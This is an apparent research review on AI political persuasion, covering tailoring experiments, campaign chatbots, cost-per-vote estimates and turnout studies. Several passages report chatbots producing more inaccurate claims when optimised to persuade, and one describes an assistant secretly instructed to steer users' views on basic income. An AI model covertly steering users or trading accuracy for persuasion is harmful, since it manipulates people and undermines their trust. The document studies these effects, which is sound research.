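Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. Perhaps the best arguments on these issues appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have written for stereotypes. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can push a model toward the most common view in a group, so that it treats all Democrats as if they held the same views.

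Two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT study objected that this result didn't settle the matter, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tried only one model and one way of instructing it, and they thought other experiments might find an advantage from tailoring.

Another experiment with GPT-4 tailored messages only by party. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had it adopt the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans, then tested the messages on 4,955 people. When GPT-4 wrote like a member of the reader's own party, its arguments for a position were 1.23 points more persuasive than its ordinary ones, and its arguments against were 1.28 points less persuasive. Neither difference was statistically significant.

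*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. This typically moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to the person were about as persuasive as generic ones. The researchers estimate that they would have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points.

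Argyle and colleagues also used a model to summarise each message's main argument. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. They report this as a sign that the experiment worked as designed, since it changed the tailoring and little else. But it also suggests that GPT-4 was giving young and old people different versions of the same argument, when the largest gains would come from finding a different argument.

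### Newer tests

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Its successors may be better at working out what would persuade a particular person, but they may also write better generic messages. The gain from tailoring is how much more persuasive a tailored message is than a generic one, so it won't necessarily grow as models improve.

The evidence since then is still mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that a 2025 study in *Science* found personalisation had only a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies of AI persuasion used one-size-fits-all messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that research has also concentrated on people in the United States and Britain. An exception is *AI meets politics* (2026), which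 examines tailoring by political orientation, age and personality across 15 countries.

Some of the most informative recent experiments are about charity and everyday decisions. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals brought in larger donations than generic ones in only one of two studies. The researchers think the successful appeals came from writers who had more in common with the recipients. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both studies.

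*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes between fitting an AI assistant's advice to a person's context and fitting its style to the person. Tailored advice changed people's decisions and made them feel more influenced, while tailored style had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of how they saw the assistant. If this holds for politics, a campaign would gain more from learning that a voter depends on a local clinic than from learning whether she is an extrovert.

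### Why the results disagree

Summaries of this research differ widely. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes most scholars as agreeing that microtargeting is persuasive, while the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites the limited effectiveness of AI-driven microtargeting as one reason to think fears about AI in elections are overblown. They differ partly because the experiments measure different things, but people may also be more alike than the theory behind tailoring assumes.

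Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, observes that political scientists have consistently found the effects of advertisements to be small and uniform. If message A moves the young by 2.6 points and the old by 2.4, and message B does the reverse, showing each group its better message gains only 0.1 points over showing everyone the same one. Tailoring may matter more for immigration, because people who disagree about it respond to different arguments. On basic income, a good argument may work on most people who haven't thought about it much.

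Matching the message to the customer's gender would not have helped in a field experiment on retirement savings. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing* covers 18,288 customers who received a message about either what they could gain by saving more or what they could lose by not doing so. The researchers estimate that 829 customers would have made an extra contribution if everyone had received the loss message, compared with 783 if women had received the loss message and men the gain message. Judging by these figures, the loss message worked better for both sexes, so dividing customers by gender could only reduce the total. A different way of dividing them might have done better.

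Even where different messages work best for different groups, a campaign can misjudge which group a person belongs to or what that group wants to hear. In the party experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, readers correctly identified which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 per cent of the time. The experiments also made the task easier than it would be for a campaign, because GPT-4 got its facts about the participants from the participants themselves. A campaign has to infer many of them, with the kind of errors that Hersh described to the Senate.

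The choice of comparison can reverse a study's conclusion about whether tailoring works. In Hackenburg and Margetts' results on NATO, tailored messages were 4.66 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 2.75 points less persuasive than generic ones, and both differences were statistically significant. For a campaign, the generic message is the relevant comparison, because no campaign would choose to send people wrongly tailored messages.

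A generic message is harder for a tailored one to beat if the campaign has tested its generic messages and picked the strongest. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. According to a summary by PoliSciData, common theories were of limited use in predicting which advertisements would persuade, so campaigns that could afford to test them had an advantage. Hackenburg and Margetts called their generic condition "best message", but GPT-4 wrote those messages on the spot and nobody had picked the strongest.

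Studies that ask people to rate a message tend to find more benefit from tailoring than studies that ask whether it changed their opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats opinion change as a separate outcome from ratings. This distinction probably explains some of the difference between the results of Simchon and colleagues, who asked for ratings, and those of Argyle and colleagues, who compared people's opinions before and after.

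Opinions may not predict actions either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which studied everyday tasks, the cues that changed how persuaded people were did not detectably change how much they relied on the AI assistant. The personalised advice in *Annie, Are You Okay?* did change decisions, so tailoring can affect what people do as well as what they say. But a tailored message that improves a voter's opinion of a health bill may still not win her vote for the bill's sponsor.

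### How large a gain would have to be

Simchon and colleagues reply to worries about their small effects by pointing out that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. Velez and colleagues also describe the effects of microtargeting as modest, and say more generally that small effects from AI persuasion could matter in a close election. This is true, but how small an effect can be and still matter depends on the margin and on how many voters read the message:

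gain needed = winning margin in votes ÷ (2 × number of voters reached)

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. Joe Biden won Wisconsin in 2020 by about 20,700 votes, so reversing the result would have required about 10,350 people to switch from Biden to Trump. If a million Wisconsinites had read the Trump campaign's messages, tailoring would have had to raise the share of them choosing Trump by about 1 percentage point. With 100,000 readers, the increase would have had to be about 10 points.

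A gain of 1 point is slightly above the range consistent with Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, which measured policy opinions among people who were paying attention. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero suggests that votes for president are much harder to change. If the best single message has no effect on anyone, tailoring may have nothing to improve.

Suppose, more generously, that the best single message wins over 0.2 per cent of its readers, and that tailoring improves on this by 70 per cent, as in the study by Tappin and colleagues. Tailoring then adds 0.14 percentage points, or 1,400 switchers per million readers. That would have been far too few to change the result in Wisconsin, but more than enough in Florida in 2000, where a 537-vote margin gave George W. Bush the state and the presidency.

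Tailoring could occasionally decide an election, but so could many other things a campaign does, including testing its generic messages properly. The opposing campaign can also tailor its messages, which would cancel out some of the gain. Showing that tailoring had made the difference would be nearly impossible, because an experiment able to detect an effect of 0.1 percentage points would need about 4 million voters in each group, more than Wisconsin has registered.

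The gain is probably larger where voters have weaker preferences, as in a referendum on an unfamiliar policy or a school board race. It is certainly larger where voters can't read the generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited only people whose first language was English, so their results don't apply to the woman in Philadelphia if she reads only Vietnamese. She couldn't read a message in English, so the gain from tailoring would be the entire effect of the translated message.

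## What campaign chatbots achieve in experiments and in ordinary use

Most of the messages in those experiments were fixed texts. A campaign chatbot can also respond to what a voter says, for example if the woman in Philadelphia texts back that her clinic has already cut its hours. The number of votes this wins depends on how persuasive such conversations are and how many people are willing to have one. Researchers know far more about the first factor than the second.

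### Persuading people who have agreed to talk

The largest experiments so far involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and rate it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

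People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 percentage points toward its position, compared with the control group. Those who talked with the same model moved 3.6 points further than the readers. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the chatbots, with these results:

| Change | Added effect |
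|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (freely downloadable models) | 2.3 pp |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 pp |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

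A second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the drafts by predicting how far each would move the participant. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small free model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help or permission from a leading AI company.

Giving the models personal information about participants added 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, the most precise estimate yet of what tailoring adds. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, well within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts' earlier experiment left open. The models received each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party, but no method of tailoring added more than a point. Conversations without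 this information moved people by 8.5 points. A chatbot may need less information about a voter in advance than a letter-writer does, because the voter tells it what she thinks during the conversation.

Many of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model with web access rated 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

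Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one from the average chatbot in the experiments.

The chatbots' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

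### Candidates and campaign advertisements

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change people's views of presidential candidates. Two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump.

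The same experiment moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a version about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. The effect may have been smaller in the US presidential race because few people had much left to learn about Trump by the autumn of 2024.

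A shift of a few points on a preference scale does not mean an equal shift in vote share, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 out of 100 still prefers the other candidate. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which voters in a real campaign may not know.

The researchers had told these chatbots to stick to facts. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, compares it to the repeated finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. These explanations may be connected, because models learn partly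 from what people post online.

The comparison with advertisements relied on separate experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran a fairer test in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, some participants watched a real 30-to-60-second advertisement supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, while others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3.

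On a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points. The advertisement failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points, using a result from an earlier study adjusted for differences between the participants. This comparison also favours the chatbots, but it is less reliable than the one on immigration.

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models and had no advertisement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The chatbots had larger effects when arguing for the more liberal position. But they always argued against the participant's existing view, so the difference may come from the participants rather than the models.

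These results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that chatbots were no more persuasive than advertisements. Besides the comparison with a teacher's video, their study included an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Short advertisements won over as many people as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a slightly larger effect on a five-point scale.

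The researchers credit the improvement to better models, but they had also changed the instructions. In 2025 they told the chatbot to build rapport, listen and show vulnerability, as in "deep canvassing", a doorstep technique based on exchanging personal stories without judgement. In the British experiments, such instructions worked less well than simply telling a model to be persuasive. The later chatbots also wrote more, with medians of 614 and 757 words per conversation compared with 281 in 2025, which may account for some of the gain.

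### Why AI beat champion debaters

The best evidence that the amount a chatbot writes matters comes from a comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants discussed a British political issue by text with either an AI or a human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

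The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also found 87 talented amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
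|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Amateurs selected by tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight more hours to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and let them look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably outperformed the AI.

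The AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Because this gave the AI an obvious advantage, the researchers made some of its replies as short and slow as a debater's. In those conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points. People exchanged about as many messages with the restricted AI as with the unrestricted one, so the lead did not disappear simply because they gave up waiting for replies.

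The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as much weaker and said they had learned much less, while their sense of being understood fell by less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This evidence suggests that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it could supply more facts than anyone could type, and that it needed no special insight into people.

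The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so claims did not need to be true to be associated with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied, with a correlation of 0.05. Since voters can't be relied on to notice inaccurate claims, whoever builds and runs a campaign chatbot is mostly responsible for keeping its claims accurate.

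This explanation is tentative. The researchers shortened and slowed the AI's replies together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed. They also did not assign the number of claims at random, so groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways.

Chen, Kalla and Le found evidence that facts don't always help. They gave some chatbots the instructions that had worked best in Britain, which were to argue with information. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had no association with opinion change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, though a chatbot may suggest one because the person already seems convinced. Volume probably explains why AI beats people at typing arguments,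 but not the differences between models.

If chatbots persuade better because they write more, text messaging is a poor way to use them. A 294-word reply would fill about eleven standard text messages. A chatbot that keeps its texts to a normal length may persuade no better than a well-prepared volunteer, although it can talk with thousands of people at once. A chat window on a website would allow longer replies.

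The effects in the British contest also faded, so a campaign would do better to hold its conversations shortly before an election than many months earlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### When politics has to come up by itself

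All these participants had agreed to discuss whatever topic the researchers gave them, whereas most people use chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe or writing an email. For their field experiment, Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

After 3,160 people had used an AI assistant normally for four weeks, researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One group kept the ordinary assistant. Another got an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, but no more than once per conversation. The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

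Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with the unannounced persuasion and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance.

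Basic income should have been an easy topic for persuasion, because few Americans have firm views about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and began suggesting economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent had encountered it, but the assistant had mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

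Lack of exposure explained only part of the small effect. Among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant usually made its point in passing. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities to persuade them received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but they changed their minds no more than others did.

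The assistant could have pushed harder, but its users were already somewhat more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to call it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but the assistant had been restrained, and a company that loses users also loses the chance to persuade them.

The experiment is closer to an AI company secretly steering its users than to a campaign texting voters. A campaign chatbot can raise politics in its first sentence and argue openly, so the figure for its conversations should be closer to 0.36 than to 0.034. But unlike an assistant's users, most people who get a campaign's text have not chosen to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether people will sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

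Voters seldom bring up politics with a chatbot themselves, so a campaign cannot count on them to start the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude. Only about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. The people who do raise politics are likely to be those most interested in it, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

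### From conversations to votes

The number of votes a campaign chatbot wins is a product of three numbers:

votes moved = people contacted × share who converse × change in vote probability

Suppose each conversation in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race raised the chance of a vote for the group's candidate by 3 percentage points. The formula then gives 1,100,000 × 0.0091 × 0.03, or about 300 votes. At the five cents per text assumed earlier, each vote would cost about $180.

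Nobody measured the 3 points, so the rows below show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Every row keeps the total cost at $55,000.

| Hypothetical case | Share who converse | Change in vote probability | Votes moved | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 0.9% | 3 pp | 300 | $183 |
| Voters as persuadable as in Canada or Poland | 0.9% | 10 pp | 1,000 | $55 |
| More voters reply | 5% | 3 pp | 1,650 | $33 |
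| The effect mostly disappears outside a survey | 0.9% | 0.4 pp | 40 | $1,375 |

A better chatbot can do little to raise the share of people who converse with it. Even if it won over everyone who replied, it would gain 10,000 votes, from less than 1 per cent of the people texted. Exposure is therefore the main limit. Doubling the reply rate would gain as many votes as doubling the persuasive effect, and the reply rate has far more room to grow.

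The published cost estimates, from Chen and colleagues, are $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for advertisements. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, from the version of the study in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, not someone who switches candidates.

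The researchers recruited people in three ways to find out what a conversation costs. Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot cost $3.68 per conversation, including five cents for running the model. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64 because many more accepted. A conversation on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39. The researchers assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey experiment, which puts the cost per person persuaded at $74, $53 and $48 respectively.

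The researchers assumed that the chatbot would keep 100 per cent of its effect outside the survey, but that a YouTube advertisement would keep only 1 per cent. The advertisement's lasting effect in the survey was also about 5 points, but viewers at home pay less attention, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The experts' answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. Using 1 per cent gives an effect of 0.05 points and, at an assumed $50 per thousand views, a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

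The conclusion that chatbots are cheaper depends on assuming that chatbots and advertising keep very different shares of their effect. If advertising kept 14 per cent, the experts' median, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who types replies is clearly paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that the people they recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those in the survey. The $7 figure is also hard to believe, because field experiments rarely detect any effect of campaign advertising on votes. The study shows that conversations are cheap to buy in small numbers, but not which method costs less per vote.

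Buying conversations in large numbers is harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (0.9 per cent) said at least two things to the chatbot, the same share as replied in Wisconsin without being paid. The researchers estimate that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

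### How people judge the approach

The votes-moved formula leaves out people who see the invitation and don't accept it. They may think less of the sender for asking and for using a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom.

Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform people or change their minds, and whether it would use a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. Nobody had a conversation with either. The table gives the average differences on seven-point scales.

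| Reaction | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK | AI instead of human: US | AI instead of human: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |
| Feels like a threat to their freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Finds the approach acceptable | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expects a positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
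| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Thinks worse of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

\* Not statistically significant.

People disliked being targeted for persuasion mostly because they felt pushed. Their objection to AI was less about pressure than propriety, as many thought campaigns shouldn't use it. Using AI damaged the organisation's reputation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, slightly more than trying to persuade did.

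The two penalties did not make each other worse, as the researchers had expected. In the UK they partly overlapped, so a campaign trying to change people's minds lost less by using AI than one trying only to inform them. In both countries, people who worried more about AI in general reacted more strongly against it.

The AI made no difference to how willing people said they were to take part. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more favourable to the chatbot on this question, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. Answers about an imaginary invitation are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real one. Still, these answers give no sign that AI itself drives people away from the conversation, and it seems more likely to reduce goodwill towards the campaign.

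In the college-fees experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were equally persuasive whether they introduced themselves as human or as AI. Hiding the AI would therefore gain a campaign nothing among people who talk to the chatbot. It might spare the campaign some disapproval from everyone else, at the risk of a worse reaction if they found out.

This disapproval matters because far more people receive the text than reply to it. In the hypothetical Wisconsin calculation, the conversations gained 300 votes, while about 1.09 million people got a text and didn't answer. If just three in every 10,000 of them decided not to vote for the candidate because of the text, the lost votes would cancel the gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured opinions of the sender rather than votes, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss is that large.

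## Effects on turnout and other political participation

A campaign can gain votes without changing anyone's mind. Dev, the supporter in the earlier example who rarely votes, already prefers its candidate, so the campaign gains a vote if it gets him to the polls. This should be easier than persuading Carl, because Dev only has to find an hour to vote, while Carl would have to abandon his own side.

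The case for tailoring is also stronger for turnout than for persuasion, because people fail to vote for different reasons and a message that deals with one reason may be useless against another. Some people may simply forget and need a reminder. Others may not know where their polling place is. Others may intend to vote but never arrange childcare, and asking them to plan when they will vote and how they will get there could help. Someone who knows when and where to vote but can't be bothered might go if he thought his neighbours would find out that he hadn't, or if the election seemed to affect an issue he cared about. A volunteer with enough time could find out which of these problems a person has. A chatbot could in principle do the same for a million people, in their own languages, for a few cents each.

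Researchers have tested all these approaches, often in real elections and with official records of who voted. Some of them work, but their effects are usually much smaller than this argument implies.

### Letters about the neighbours

The largest effect came from social pressure. Eleven days before Michigan's primary election of August 2006, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent letters to about 80,000 randomly chosen households and nothing to another 100,000. Every letter told people to do their civic duty and vote. Some letters said no more than that, and others added one of three things, with these results from J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*:

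| What the letter added to the appeal | Increase in turnout |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 pp |
| Researchers were studying who voted | 2.5 pp |
| The household's own voting record | 4.9 pp |
| The neighbours' voting records | 8.1 pp |

The letters with voting records also promised an update after the election, so the neighbours would learn who had stayed at home. The neighbours letter raised turnout by more than a quarter from the 29.7 per cent among households that got no letter. Each extra vote cost $1.93, compared with about $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign. Recipients also voted more often in three later elections, but not in the November 2008 presidential election.

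This letter was tailored, since every street got different names. But the senders only had to copy a public record, not guess the recipients' opinions or personalities, so they avoided most of the errors that weaken other kinds of tailoring.

Campaigns have a reason not to send households their neighbours' voting records. According to J-PAL, many of the households that received them phoned to ask the senders to take them off the list. The senders were researchers, but a candidate who signed such a letter could lose some of the votes it produced.

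### Reminders among friends

Bond and colleagues (2012) tested a friendly form of social pressure on 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Most of them saw a reminder to vote that showed which of their friends had reported voting. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public records and found that this message raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among those who logged in. The reminder was more effective with friends' names than without them.

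An effect of that size can still produce many votes if the audience is large enough. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) estimated that about 60,000 people voted because they saw the message and another 280,000 because a close friend saw it.

The researchers repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. A Facebook banner reminded users that it was Election Day, linked to a tool for finding their polling place, and let them tell friends that they had voted. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among people assigned to see both the banner and their friends' announcements, and 73.91 per cent among people assigned to see neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for who had voted in 2010 raised the estimated effect to 0.24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The comparison was imprecise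 because Facebook withheld both messages from only about 1 per cent of users.

Jones and colleagues estimated that each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by 0.10 percentage points. People had about five such friends on average, so together they added 0.5 points, twice the direct effect. The estimated total was 270,000 extra voters, 180,000 of them from the effect on friends. That total comes from multiplying very small estimates by very large numbers, so it could be wrong by a lot, but the evidence that some effect spread between friends is fairly good.

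Campaigns can ask supporters to message their friends, as some supporters did through the app Outvote before the 2018 midterms. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* estimates that these messages raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among the friends they reached. The confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 15.3 points, so the effect might be as large as the Michigan letters' or not much larger than an ordinary reminder's.

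Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, re-created the 2010 experiment with 20,000 users simulated by language models. As in the original, messages about friends worked better than plain reminders, but the effect sizes differed. The match in direction is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of the experiment.

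### Texts and chatbots

Texting is closer to what campaign chatbots do. In the largest published trial, the nonprofit Vote.org texted people in more than two dozen states before the 2018 midterms. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that the trial included about 7.1 million people and that the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points.

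Texts that only encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner but did not increase turnout. Katherine Haenschen, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a text needs to mention Election Day and the social side of voting. Some of the texts in the trial reminded people that voting records are public, a much milder version of the Michigan letter.

Smaller tests produced similar results. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results* covers get-out-the-vote texts to people with no previous connection to the sender. Texts giving the address and opening hours of the voter's polling place raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points, at a cost of $128 per extra vote. Texts encouraging people to make a plan had no detectable effect, although they also differed in timing and personalisation. VoteAmerica reports that in Texas and Florida in 2018, a standard reminder raised turnout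 by 0.5 percentage points at about $45 per extra vote, and that adding the names of the candidates for governor didn't help.

Texts seem to work better in some other countries. *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues) pooled four Danish experiments with more than 300,000 voters and found that texts raised turnout by an average of 0.74 percentage points. In one of the experiments, texts sent before Election Day raised turnout more than texts sent on the day.

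Resistbot is a chatbot that people text to send messages to Congress. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2019, it reminded some of its users to vote and told them where and when they could. Christopher Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, found that this raised their turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot had measured smaller increases in its own unpublished experiments in 2018. The company gave Mann the data and paid him less than $2,500 for his time, but it had no right to review his paper.

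An increase of 1.8 points is several times the increase from American texts to strangers. However, Resistbot's users had chosen a political chatbot and were used to hearing from it, whereas most people who get a campaign's text have never heard of the sender. The message was also a simple reminder with practical information. The trial therefore doesn't show that conversation raised turnout, since the same users might have responded just as well to an ordinary text from an organisation they trusted.

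As of December 2026, no randomised trial seems to have been published on whether texting by language models raises turnout. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a field experiment with AI conversations on WhatsApp during Brazil's October elections, but the experiment aims to reduce conspiracy beliefs and increase trust in elections. Vendors have had plenty of opportunities to run a turnout trial. Convos told Javaid that it hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026 and had signed up about half that number.

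Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race was a good opportunity to test whether messaging affects turnout. If Defend Our Courts had withheld its messages from a random 100,000 of the 1.1 million people on its list, it could have reliably detected a change in turnout of about half a percentage point. Wisconsin Public Radio mentions no such comparison.

The older results allow a rough guess. If the group's opening texts worked as well as Vote.org's, and the conversations raised turnout as much as Resistbot's reminder, the texts would have produced 1,100,000 × 0.0025 = 2,750 extra voters and the conversations 10,000 × 0.018 = 180. If this is roughly right, most of a texting campaign's effect on turnout comes from the first message, which hardly needs AI.

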